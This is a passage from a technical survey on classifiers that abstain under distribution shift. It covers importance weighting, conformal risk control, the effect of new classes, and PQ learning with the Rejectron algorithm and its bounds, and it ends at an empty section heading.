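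which comes to 36% of the sample here, or 360 answers. This formula uses only the weights and ignores where the errors are. In the example they are concentrated among the night pictures, which have the large weights, so the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 226 labelled answers drawn from the new mix. Its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, on an estimate of 4.5%.

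Besides unchanged label probabilities, the derivation requires $p(x) > 0$ wherever the selector answers and $q(x) > 0$. In practice, the usual requirement is that all of $Q$'s inputs lie within $P$'s support. Guarantees for inputs outside that support need a selector that learns which unfamiliar inputs to refuse. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, also require the weights to have a finite upper bound. They note that the available data don't allow a direct test of whether the label probabilities are stable, because the deployment labels are unobserved.

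### Guarantees with known and estimated weights

Conformal methods can use the same weights. Under covariate shift, each calibration example and the new input count in proportion to $w$, instead of the equal $1/(n+1)$ they get without weighting. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that this preserves the guarantee for its class of losses when the weights are known, even if they have no upper bound. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee is still an average over calibration sets, so it does not limit how often a single set produces a bad threshold.

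More recent results do limit that probability. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) proves such bounds for conformal prediction sets, where "coverage" is the chance that a set contains the true answer. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends Learn then Test to a shifted target distribution. One of its theorems controls a risk conditional on a chosen event, which is selective risk when that event is acceptance by the selector.

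Large weights make these guarantees less precise, as in the night pictures. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the bounds under covariate shift depend on the sum of squared weights. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the main error term grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. For selecting many inputs at once, *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) proves that the expected share of false selections stays at or below its target as the calibration sample grows, if the weights have an upper bound. Bai and Jin also extend their method to covariate shift.

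Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested weighted conformal prediction on quantities such as the strength of concrete, with intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. If a new input's weight is too large compared with the calibration weights, the method returns an infinite interval, which counts as an abstention. On six datasets where deployment inputs overlapped with training inputs, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 91% of the time overall and 83% in the worst subgroup. Weighted intervals raised these figures to 95% and 92% on inputs where the method did not abstain, but it abstained on 26% of inputs.

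These abstentions resulted from the small effective sample, which better weight estimates would not have fixed. Lawal and colleagues tested whether errors in the estimated weights were responsible by substituting the exact weights, which they knew because they had constructed the shift. The abstention rate rose slightly, to 28%.

Five datasets also had a harder version, in which all deployment inputs lay outside the training range, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data. The method abstained on 98% of these inputs on average. Abstaining is appropriate because no weighting of the training data can be used to estimate the size of the errors in the new region. However, the weights come from a fitted model and can be finite where the true ratio is infinite, so the method sometimes answers when it should abstain. On the concrete data, it gave intervals for 3% of the inputs,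 and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength.

Outside such constructed tests, users usually have to estimate the weights. One way is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, which needs no deployment labels. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from deployment, then $w(x)$ is approximately $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. *Conformal Risk Control* suggests this approach but leaves the guarantee with estimated weights to future research. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, say that estimating the weights can be prohibitive for images, and propose a method that avoids it.

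Another option is to cap the weights, as in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026). Capped weights take fewer samples to learn, but capping introduces a bias that a guarantee must account for. If the night weight of 5 in the example were capped at 3, the weighted error rate would be 3.6%, below the true 4.5%.

The sharpest result on estimated weights comes from Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*. Their user has labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$, and wants to certify two things at once: a selective risk of at most $r^*$ and a coverage above some minimum. Liu and colleagues test the risk through the equivalent condition

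$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,g\,(\ell-r^*)]\le0.$$

Liu and colleagues prove that if the user knows only an upper bound on the weights, no valid procedure can reliably certify every case that it should, however much data it has. Their proof sets the error limit and the minimum coverage at 50% each, with the best achievable coverage well above that minimum. Intuitively, when the set of inputs is rich, deployment pictures almost never repeat labelled ones exactly, so without further structure the two samples can't show whether deployment favours the pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

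Certification becomes possible if the user divides the inputs beforehand into a fixed number of cells, such as day and night, and the weight is constant within each cell. The user then has to estimate only one weight per cell, but the guarantee depends on the choice of cells. If the move also changed the mix of animals within the night pictures, a single night weight could be wrong for all of them.

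Even with this assumption, Liu and colleagues' procedure issued certificates in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with the exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated ones. None of the certificates was false. Three comparison methods without the joint guarantee had statistically significant violations in 40, 108 and 662 settings. The procedure issued no certificates when Liu and colleagues applied it to a question-answering system moved from the SQuAD benchmark to NewsQA, which consists of questions about news articles.

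### What new classes do to the error rate

Suppose a share $s$ of deployment inputs belongs to new classes, while the known-class inputs still follow $P$. The selector accepts a fraction $t$ of the known-class inputs and a fraction $a$ of the new-class inputs. The error rate among the accepted known-class inputs is $r$.

Out of all deployment inputs, a share $(1-s)t$ is known and accepted, and a fraction $r$ of those answers is wrong. A further share $sa$ is new and accepted, and all of those answers are wrong. The selective risk is therefore

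$$R=\frac{(1-s)\,t\,r+s\,a}{(1-s)\,t+s\,a}.$$

Let the animal classifier accept 90% of known animals with a 2% error rate, and let 20% of deployment pictures show animals outside its ten classes. If it accepts 30% of those, then

$$R=\frac{0.8\times0.9\times0.02+0.2\times0.3}{0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3}=\frac{0.0744}{0.78}\approx9.5\%.$$

The certificate for known animals is still correct, but the user sees nearly five times as many errors per answer. Solving the formula for $a$ gives the highest acceptance rate for new classes that keeps the overall risk at or below a target $r^*$:

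$$a\le\frac{(1-s)\,t\,(r^*-r)}{s\,(1-r^*)}.$$

To meet a 5% target, the selector could accept at most about 11.4% of new animals while still accepting 90% of known ones.

Coverage has a limit too. Correct answers are possible only on known classes, so they cannot exceed a share $1-s$ of all inputs. Since correct answers make up $\phi(1-R)$ of all inputs,

$$\phi\le\frac{1-s}{1-R}.$$

At zero risk, coverage cannot exceed $1-s$, even for a perfect classifier. With the same $t$, $r$ and 5% target as before, the effect depends strongly on the share of new classes:

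| Share of new-class inputs | Risk if the selector accepts 30% of them | Highest acceptance rate that keeps risk at 5% | Highest possible coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | no limit | 100% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 54% | 100% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 11.4% | 84% |
| 50% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 53% |

A labelled sample from $P$ gives a bound on $r$ and an estimate of $t$, but no information about $s$ or $a$. If 20% of the inputs are new animals, the selective risk under the same certificate can range from 2%, if the selector refuses all of them, to 23%, if it accepts all of them. Collecting more labelled pictures of the ten known animals reduces the uncertainty about $r$ but barely changes this range.

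### Why weights cannot correct for new classes

If the new animals look unlike anything in training, they lie outside $P$'s support. There $p(x)=0$, so $q(x)/p(x)$ is undefined, and the labelled sample contains no picture that could receive the extra weight. Known pictures make up 80% of deployment instead of 100%, so each of them has the weight 0.8. In the weighted formula for selective risk, this factor cancels:

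$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[0.8\,\ell\,g]}{\mathbb{E}_P[0.8\,g]}=r=2\%.$$

The weighted estimate is 2%, as it was before the shift, while the true risk is 9.5%. The weights average 0.8 over $P$ instead of 1, which would reveal that a fifth of the deployment inputs lies where $P$ has no probability. But the average would be the same whether that fifth consisted of zebras or charcoal horses. Any procedure that rescales the weights to average 1 also removes this clue.

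If the new inputs look like known ones, the weights exist but don't correct the risk estimate. When violas reach the classifier that has a label for violins but none for violas, pictures of violin-shaped instruments become more common, so their weight goes up. But all the labelled pictures of this kind show violins, and the answer "violin" is right for each of them. Reweighting counts these right answers more heavily and can even lower the estimated risk, although the true risk on such pictures has risen. Reweighting fails here because $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$, and no function of $x$ alone can correct for that.

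Lawal and colleagues' benchmark has a regression counterpart to the violas. They trained models on aircraft engines with one kind of fault and tested them on engines that could have another. The sensor readings overlapped, so the fitted weights were finite. Weighted conformal prediction answered 63% of the inputs, and its intervals contained the true remaining life for 97% of those. The method's theorem doesn't explain this coverage, because the relation between readings and remaining life had changed.

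Learning to reject new classes needs either examples of them or assumptions that link them to the known classes.

### When the unfamiliar inputs have already been labelled

Priye and colleagues' experiments may appear to contradict this. They used CLINC150, a collection of short user requests that a system must assign to one of its supported intents. Out-of-scope requests, which match no supported intent, made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test set. The system had to reach 90% precision, or equivalently a selective risk of at most 10%.

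For the controlled tests, Priye and colleagues trained five models and ran 30 repetitions on each, with separate requests for certification and deployment. One group of tests changed only how often out-of-scope requests arrived. When they made up 30% of deployment traffic, the old threshold's precision fell to 75.3%. Two kinds of reweighting recovered some or all of the loss:

| Method at 30% out-of-scope traffic | Precision | Coverage |
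|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with the exact frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighting with estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Reweighting with the exact frequencies met the target but left more than half of the traffic unanswered. Estimated weights left less unanswered but missed the target. At 30% out-of-scope traffic and 90% precision, coverage could be at most $0.7/0.9$, or 78%, so the out-of-scope inputs do not account for all the refusals.

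The exact method probably loses some certificates because of the way it reweights. It discards labelled examples at random until the remaining ones have the deployment mix. If the certification sample has 6.25% out-of-scope requests, as the pool does, the weights are $0.30/0.0625=4.8$ for these requests and $0.70/0.9375=0.747$ for the rest. The method can then keep only about 21% of the sample, and a smaller sample supports fewer certificates.

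Reweighting worked here because the certification sample contained out-of-scope requests, labelled as such. These examples give $a$ in the mixture formula at every threshold, and the known deployment frequency gives $s$. The weights depend on the category, not on the input alone. Only the category frequencies changed, which is one meaning of "label shift". Reweighting assumes that out-of-scope requests in deployment resemble those in the certification sample. If users start making a new kind of out-of-scope request that the model confuses with a supported intent more often than the old ones, the value of $a$ from the old sample will be too low.

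A second group of tests left the inputs unchanged and turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors. Priye and colleagues point out that the input weights are then 1 everywhere and give no information about the change. At 5% severity, recalibrating on new deployment labels gave a precision of 91.3% at 51.7% coverage. At 10% severity, no repetition produced a certificate, even with new labels.

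Monitoring can warn the user that a certificate may no longer apply. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, certify coverage much as the 2017 procedure certifies risk. If coverage in a deployment window falls below the bound, that is evidence of a shift, and measuring coverage requires no labels. But a fall in coverage can't distinguish charcoal horses from zebras, and coverage doesn't change if errors change while inputs stay the same. Detecting such a change in errors requires deployment labels. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic, and it detected a change of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

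## What can be guaranteed under any covariate shift?

Reweighting can give a deployment error rate only where training and deployment inputs overlap, so it doesn't help with a charcoal drawing of a horse if the training data contained no drawings. Goldwasser and colleagues removed the overlap requirement. Their guarantee holds for every training distribution $P$ and deployment distribution $Q$, and even when an adversary picks the deployment inputs, provided a single rule from a known class labels all inputs correctly. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and a batch of unlabelled inputs from $Q$, and may abstain.

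The theory uses two labels, 0 and 1, and at first assumes they are noise-free. As before, $f$ is the trained classifier and $g$ is the selector. The true labelling rule is $f^*$.

### Why abstaining is not enough

A predictor that must always answer has no protection against arbitrary shifts. If $P$ produces the same picture every time, training reveals only that picture's label, and deployment can consist entirely of other pictures. Similarly, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that when a system learns to act by imitating an expert, even infinite training data can't determine the right action if training and test situations don't overlap. Even a very accurate classifier isn't safe, because an adversary who finds one input it gets wrong can send that input repeatedly.

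Abstaining helps, but the learner also needs to see unlabelled deployment inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show why with a simple class of rules. Inputs are numbers, and the true rule labels numbers in some unknown interval 1 and all others 0.

Suppose first that the training points labelled 1 run from 3 to 5, and that the nearest points labelled 0 are at 2 and 6. Every input from 3 to 5 must have label 1, and every input up to 2 or from 6 on must have label 0. Only the gaps between 2 and 3 and between 5 and 6 are uncertain, so a selector that rejects inputs in both gaps makes no errors, even without unlabelled inputs.

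If all the training labels are 0, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error selector, which answers only where all rules that fit the training data agree, would then abstain on every input that didn't occur in training. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that abstaining wherever the training data don't determine the label can mean abstaining on every test input, even when $P=Q$. Always answering 0 could instead be wrong on every test input, since $Q$ may put all its inputs inside the true interval.

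With a batch of unlabelled test inputs, the learner can reject every gap that contains more than $k$ of them and answer 0 elsewhere. The true interval contains no training input, so it lies within a single gap. If the learner rejects that gap, it makes no errors. Otherwise the gap contains at most $k$ test inputs, so it makes at most $k$ errors.

With 100,000 training inputs, 100,000 test inputs from $Q$ and $k=1{,}000$, at most 1% of the test batch gets a wrong answer. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 1,000 test inputs each, and with so many training inputs, even the largest gap typically has only about 0.012% of the probability under $P$. The rejected gaps therefore make up at most about 1.2% of $P$, so the selector still answers nearly all inputs that resemble the training data.

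### VC dimension and PQ learning

Extending this argument beyond intervals requires a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. The usual one is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some rule in the class produces exactly those labels (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*). The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

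Intervals shatter any two numbers, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither. They can't shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $m$ inputs in only about $m^d$ ways, even if the class is infinite, as it is for intervals. For large $m$, this is far fewer than the $2^m$ conceivable labelings.

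PQ learning sets a limit on two quantities, the rejection rate on $P$ and the rate of accepted errors on $Q$:

$$\text{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)=0],\qquad \text{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[g(x)=1\ \text{and}\ f(x)\neq f^*(x)].$$

A learner PQ-learns a class if, for all distributions $P$ and $Q$, every true rule $f^*$ in the class and all positive $\epsilon$ and $\delta$,

$$\Pr[\text{rej}_P+\text{err}_Q\le\epsilon]\ge1-\delta$$

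once it has enough labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$. The probability is over the draw of both samples. Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, not the cost of abstaining as in Chow's rule. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The full definition also requires a polynomial running time, which is harder to achieve.

### Why the limit on rejections applies to $P$

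A user would rather have a limit on abstentions in deployment. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that this is impossible in general, because $P$ and $Q$ may be very different. If nothing in deployment resembles the training data, abstaining on every input may be the only safe choice. The limit on abstentions under $P$ still rules out a selector that always abstains, since it would also abstain on every input from $P$.

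Rejections on $Q$ have a limit that depends on how far $Q$ is from $P$. The total variation distance,

$$|P-Q|_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|,$$

is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no input in common. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

$$\text{rej}_Q\le\text{rej}_P+|P-Q|_{\text{TV}}.$$

To see why, suppose we draw an input from $P$ and sometimes replace it with another, so that the final input follows $Q$. By the definition of the distance, we can do this with a replacement probability of $|P-Q|_{\text{TV}}$. The selector can reject the final input only if it would have rejected the original or if the original was replaced, and the two terms on the right are the probabilities of these events.

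This limit can be very loose. Suppose a system learns to tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones using 100 equally common species, then meets ten equally common species in deployment, nine familiar and one new. The distance is 0.91, so even with no rejections on $P$, the inequality allows the selector to reject 91% of deployment inputs. But a selector that rejects nothing under $P$ must answer for all nine familiar species, so it can reject at most 10%. A second inequality accounts for this by stating that inputs at most $\Lambda$ times as common in deployment as in training contribute at most $\Lambda\cdot\text{rej}_P$ to the rejection rate on $Q$.

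Both limits are averages, so a selector can refuse every person in a group that makes up 4% of the training distribution and still meet a 4.5% limit. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning where the training data underrepresent some groups, as can happen when classifying gender from photographs of faces. They recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

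### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

Rejectron, the algorithm behind the guarantee, takes $n$ labelled training examples, $n$ unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance $\epsilon$. It searches for other classifiers that fit the training data equally well but label the test inputs differently.

1. Fit $f$ to the training examples. The true rule is in the class and the labels have no noise, so $f$ can fit them perfectly.
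2. Find a challenger: a classifier in the class that agrees with $f$ on all training inputs and disagrees with it on as many of the still-answered test inputs as possible.
3. If the challenger disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test batch, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject all inputs on which the two disagree, including future ones, and go back to step 2.

The final selector answers an input only if $f$ and all the challengers that it kept give that input the same label.

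The learner can find the challenger by ordinary training on a dataset with $n+1$ copies of each training example, labelled as $f$ labels it, and one copy of each still-answered test input, with the opposite of $f$'s label. Misclassifying one training example counts as $n+1$ errors, more than misclassifying every test input. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset therefore agrees with $f$ on all the training examples and disagrees with $f$ on as many of these test inputs as possible.

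In the interval example with only 0s in the training data, suppose $f$ answers 0 everywhere. The best challenger is an interval that fills the gap with the most test inputs. Rejectron rejects the test inputs in that gap, then those in the gap with the next most, and stops when no remaining gap contains more than $\epsilon n$ test inputs. This procedure is the earlier rule with $k=\epsilon n$.

### Why it works

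The limit on errors holds because the true rule $f^*$ is always a possible challenger. Both $f^*$ and $f$ fit the training data, so they agree on every training input. On the test batch, $f^*$ disagrees with $f$ exactly where $f$ is wrong. If $f$'s errors on the inputs still answered made up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test batch, Step 2 would find $f^*$ or a challenger that disagrees with $f$ even more, and Rejectron would not stop. So when Rejectron stops, errors on answered inputs make up at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test batch, and the learner does not need to know which challenger is the true rule.

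For rejections, the argument starts with the training inputs, which Rejectron never rejects because every challenger agrees with $f$ on them. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test batch, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds, and a small number of classifiers from the class determines the selector. So on any $2n$ inputs, selectors built from $f$ and $T$ challengers can produce at most $(2n)^{d(T+1)}$ different rejection patterns.

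Suppose we draw $2n$ inputs from $P$ and split them at random into $n$ training inputs and $n$ fresh ones. If a fixed pattern rejects $s$ of the $2n$ inputs, the chance that all $s$ land in the fresh half is at most $2^{-s}$. Multiplying this by the number of patterns bounds the chance that any selector accepts all the training inputs but rejects many fresh ones. The rejection rate on $P$ is therefore at most about $d\log n/(n\epsilon)$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means fewer errors but potentially more rejections.

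URejectron, a variant by the same researchers, chooses what to reject without using any training labels. In each round, it looks for two classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. The pair $f$ and $f^*$ is always one of the candidates, so the same argument about errors applies. Because URejectron ignores labels, users can combine it with a separately trained classifier for more than two classes.

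However, URejectron may reject inputs whose labels are certain. If training numbers 3 and 5 both have label 1, every interval that fits also contains 4, so Rejectron answers 1 there. URejectron doesn't use the labels to decide what to reject, so it also compares intervals that don't fit them. A narrow interval around 4 and an empty interval agree on 3 and 5 but disagree on 4, so URejectron rejects test inputs near 4 if there are enough of them. It also has a harder fitting problem because it searches over pairs of classifiers.

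### How large the bound is

Goldwasser and colleagues balance the two rates by setting

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron then satisfies $\text{err}_Q\le2\epsilon^*$ and $\text{rej}_P\le\epsilon^*$ for any $P$ and $Q$. The factor of 2 accounts for generalizing from the test batch to future inputs from $Q$.

For intervals, $d=2$. With $n=100{,}000$ and a failure probability of 5%, the square root is 0.0442 and the second term is 0.0005, so $\epsilon^*$ is about 0.045. Accepted errors then make up at most about 8.9% of $Q$, and the selector rejects at most about 4.5% of $P$. Lowering these limits to 2% and 1% would require about 2.5 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. With $d=100$ and the original 100,000 examples, the limit on accepted errors is about 63%.

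A related theorem covers an adversary who knows the classifier, the true rule and the algorithm. The adversary starts with $n$ test inputs drawn from $P$ and replaces as many as it likes with arbitrary inputs, which keep their correct labels under $f^*$. For the same $d$, $n$ and $\delta$, errors and rejections of unaltered inputs each make up at most 2.7% of the altered batch. These limits are lower because they apply only to the batch. A user who wants fewer errors can set $\epsilon$ to 0.2%, but the limit on rejections of unaltered inputs then rises to about 35%.

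The square root makes these limits much weaker than the usual ones. When $P=Q$ and a classifier answers every input, its error rate falls roughly in proportion to $d/n$. For $d=2$ and 100,000 examples, a standard limit on the expected error is about 0.07%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that PQ learning cannot match this rate. For every $d$, they construct a class and distributions for which the expected value of $\text{rej}_P+\text{err}_Q$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, whatever the learner does.

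In the construction, $P$ is uniform over $8n$ inputs and $Q$ is uniform over only $\sqrt{8dn}$ of them. The true rule gives label 1 to $d$ of the inputs that occur under $Q$, and the training data usually misses most of these. For $d=2$ and $n=100{,}000$, $Q$ covers about 1,265 of 800,000 inputs. If the learner rejects the inputs it hasn't seen, it rejects part of $P$. If it labels them 0, it misses 1s that are much more common under $Q$ than under $P$. Unlimited unlabelled data doesn't help, because the learner could know $Q$ exactly and still not know which inputs have label 1.

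The upper and lower limits match only in how they depend on $d$ and $n$, up to a logarithmic factor. In this example, the lower limit on the sum is about 0.04% and the theorem for Rejectron guarantees an upper limit of 13.4%, so the actual performance could be anywhere between the two.

The square root also appears when the user knows both distributions. A natural selector then refuses inputs that are more than $1/\epsilon$ times as common in deployment as in training. It rejects at most a share $\epsilon$ of $P$, and its accepted errors on $Q$ are at most $1/\epsilon$ times the classifier's error rate on $P$. If that rate is about $d/n$, setting $\epsilon=\sqrt{d/n}$ best balances the two bounds. In general, a learner can't estimate this selector from samples, because it can't tell whether $P$ and $Q$ are identical or don't overlap at all when it has few examples from a large set of possible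 inputs. Rejectron achieves nearly the same rate without estimating weights.

Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by changing the objective. In their setting, each abstention has a fixed cost $\alpha$, and the learner chooses abstentions to minimize the worst total loss over all classifiers that fit the training data. The expected loss on the test batch is at most

$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{\text{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

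With $\alpha=0.1$, a distance of 0.2 and the same $d$ and $n$ as before, the limit is about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the first term. The lower limit for PQ learning doesn't apply here because this guarantee doesn't restrict rejections on $P$ separately. It suits a user who can assign a numerical loss to abstaining.

### Few errors overall can still mean many errors per answer

The rate $\text{err}_Q$ counts accepted errors as a share of all deployment inputs. Selective risk counts them as a share of the answers only. If $\phi_Q$ is coverage on $Q$, the two are related by

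$$R_Q=\frac{\text{err}_Q}{\phi_Q}.$$

If the selector answers only 10% of $Q$, an 8.9% limit on $\text{err}_Q$ allows 89% of the answers to be wrong.

Coverage on $Q$ is at least $1-\text{rej}_P-|P-Q|_{\text{TV}}$, so the PQ guarantee also limits selective risk when the shift is not too large. With $d=2$, $n=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the limits are:

| Total variation distance | Lowest possible coverage on $Q$ | Highest possible selective risk |
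|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.2 | 75.5% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 45.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0% | no limit |

The user usually doesn't know the distance, but can estimate coverage by counting how many fresh unlabelled inputs the selector answers. Dividing the limit on $\text{err}_Q$ by this coverage gives a limit on selective risk. To guarantee a selective risk of 2% at 10% coverage, the limit on $\text{err}_Q$ must be 0.2%, and by the same formula that takes more than 300 million labelled examples.

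### Label noise

If no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Suppose the best rule has an error rate of at most $\eta$ in both training and deployment, and the learner knows $\eta$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner, however much data it has, can guarantee that the expected sum of its error rate on $Q$ and its rejection rate on $P$ is below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta=1\%$, this bound is about 3.5%.

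To see why, suppose that 14 rare inputs each make up 0.5% of the training distribution $P$. Their training labels are always 0, but the true label of one of them is 1. The deployment distribution $Q$ consists only of these 14 inputs, equally often and with correct labels. The learner can't know which one is mislabelled. If it rejects all 14, it rejects 7% of $P$, and if it answers 0 on all of them, it gets 1/14, or about 7%, of $Q$ wrong.

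Rejectron still has a guarantee here, but it needs a smaller penalty for challengers that disagree with $f$ on training inputs, because the best rule may also disagree with $f$ on some of them. For $\eta=1\%$ and unlimited data, the guarantee limits errors on $Q$ to about 30% and rejections on $P$ to about 57%. At $\eta=0.1\%$, these limits fall to about 9% and 18%.

Noise that flips each training label independently, with a probability that never exceeds a fixed limit below 50%, is less harmful in principle. The learner can use extra labelled data to recover the true labels of the $n$ training examples and then run Rejectron as before. But the number of extra examples the proof requires grows with $n^2$. For intervals, with $n=100{,}000$, a 5% failure probability and up to 10% noise, the proof requires over ten trillion extra examples, ignoring constant factors.

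### Experiments with letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of URejectron on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t). A random forest misclassified 3.6% of ordinary lower-case test images, and a small neural network misclassified 1.3%.

Each of the two deployment sets contained 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. In the natural set, the other half were capitals of the same eight letters, and the correct answer was the letter regardless of case. For the adversarial set, the researchers found one image of each letter that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing one pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256.

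This version of URejectron ran for only one round. It trained a second model to tell training images from deployment images and rejected the images that looked most like deployment images. In the reported plots of rejections on $P$ against selective risk on $Q$, a suitable threshold kept both low for each deployment set. The rejected images were mostly capitals or adversarial copies.

For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, a neural network with a built-in reject option, on the lower-case letters alone:

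| Test images | Rejected by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Natural set, half capitals | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial set, half near-copies of errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet did well on the capitals without seeing any deployment data. It failed on the adversarial set, as any selector chosen in advance can when an adversary finds an input that is accepted but misclassified and repeats it. But the 76.8% can't be the selective risk on the whole adversarial set, because with 24% of the images rejected, near-copies could make up at most 66% of the answers, and SelectiveNet made almost no errors on ordinary letters. The figure may refer to the near-copies alone.

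The experiment supports using unlabelled deployment data, but it doesn't test the theorem, because it separates training from deployment inputs with a single model, which is simpler than the algorithm in the proof. If that model is a straight-line classifier, it can miss a dense cluster of deployment inputs in the middle of the training data, whereas the full algorithm can find two straight-line classifiers that disagree on the cluster.

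Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, list several obstacles to using Rejectron in practice. It handles only two labels, the repeated training examples make the dataset for each challenger grow with $n^2$, and nothing controls overfitting. Overfitting matters most for large neural networks. A challenger flexible enough to fit any labels can match $f$ on all the training data and contradict it on every new input, so Rejectron would reject the whole test batch.

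Ginsberg and colleagues extended the method to many classes, replaced the copies with a weight in the loss function, and monitored each challenger's accuracy on unseen data from $P$. They then used the challengers to detect harmful shifts. If challengers can learn to disagree with $f$ more easily on deployment inputs than on fresh inputs from $P$, $f$ may no longer be reliable. Their test outperformed existing ones, particularly with as few as ten deployment inputs.

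### Sequences and streams

Goel and colleagues extend Rejectron to systems that take a series of actions, such as a car that learns from recordings of an expert driver. The learner receives the expert's situations and actions from the training environment, but only the situations from the new one. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, follows one policy that fits the recordings and stops when any of a small set of other policies that also fit would act differently. If Rejectron were applied separately to each step, the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth when the total penalty for mistakes in a run stays bounded, because the number of policies it compares doesn't depend on the length of the run.

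*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a model without the batch of unlabelled inputs. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary can insert any number of its own among the genuine draws from $P$. Mistakes count on all inputs, but abstentions count only on genuine ones, much as PQ learning limits rejections only on $P$. In the basic version, the learner sees the correct label after every input, even if it abstained.

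*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when the learner doesn't know $P$ and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off for this case, up to a constant factor. Over $T$ inputs, mistakes and counted abstentions can both be of order $\sqrt{dT}$, or $\sqrt{d/T}$ per input, which is the same rate as in PQ learning. If the learner knows $P$, the guarantee is far stronger, even against an adversary that adapts to the learner's answers. For $d=2$ and 100,000 inputs, the learner makes at most 80 mistakes and abstains, on average, on at most two genuine inputs.

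### The assumption about labels

All these guarantees allow the inputs to change arbitrarily but require the labelling rule to stay the same. Rejectron's proof uses this assumption when it treats $f^*$ as a possible challenger. If the law on illegal images changes after training, the new rule may contradict the training labels. If it does, Rejectron excludes the new rule as a challenger, and the limit on errors no longer holds. The rule must also give every deployment input a label that the classifier can output, so the guarantee does not cover new classes.

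Whether the theorem applies depends on the label space. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) describes a later experiment in which a classifier was trained to separate even from odd digits using only images of 0 to 5, then tested on all ten digits. The simplest version of URejectron achieved high accuracy and rejected mostly digits from 6 to 9. These digits look new, but each is still even or odd, so the assumption holds. If the same training images had been labeled 0 to 5 instead, a 7 would have had no valid label and the theorem would not have applied.

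## Can those guarantees be met by an efficient algorithm?

The bounds for Rejectron cover the number of examples it needs, but not its running time. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of input features $d$ and with $1/\epsilon$. If PQ learning has to work for every training distribution, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist, even for very simple classes of rules. One is much more likely to exist when the training inputs follow a known distribution or when the learner can choose which inputs to have labelled.

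### The cost of an exact error minimiser

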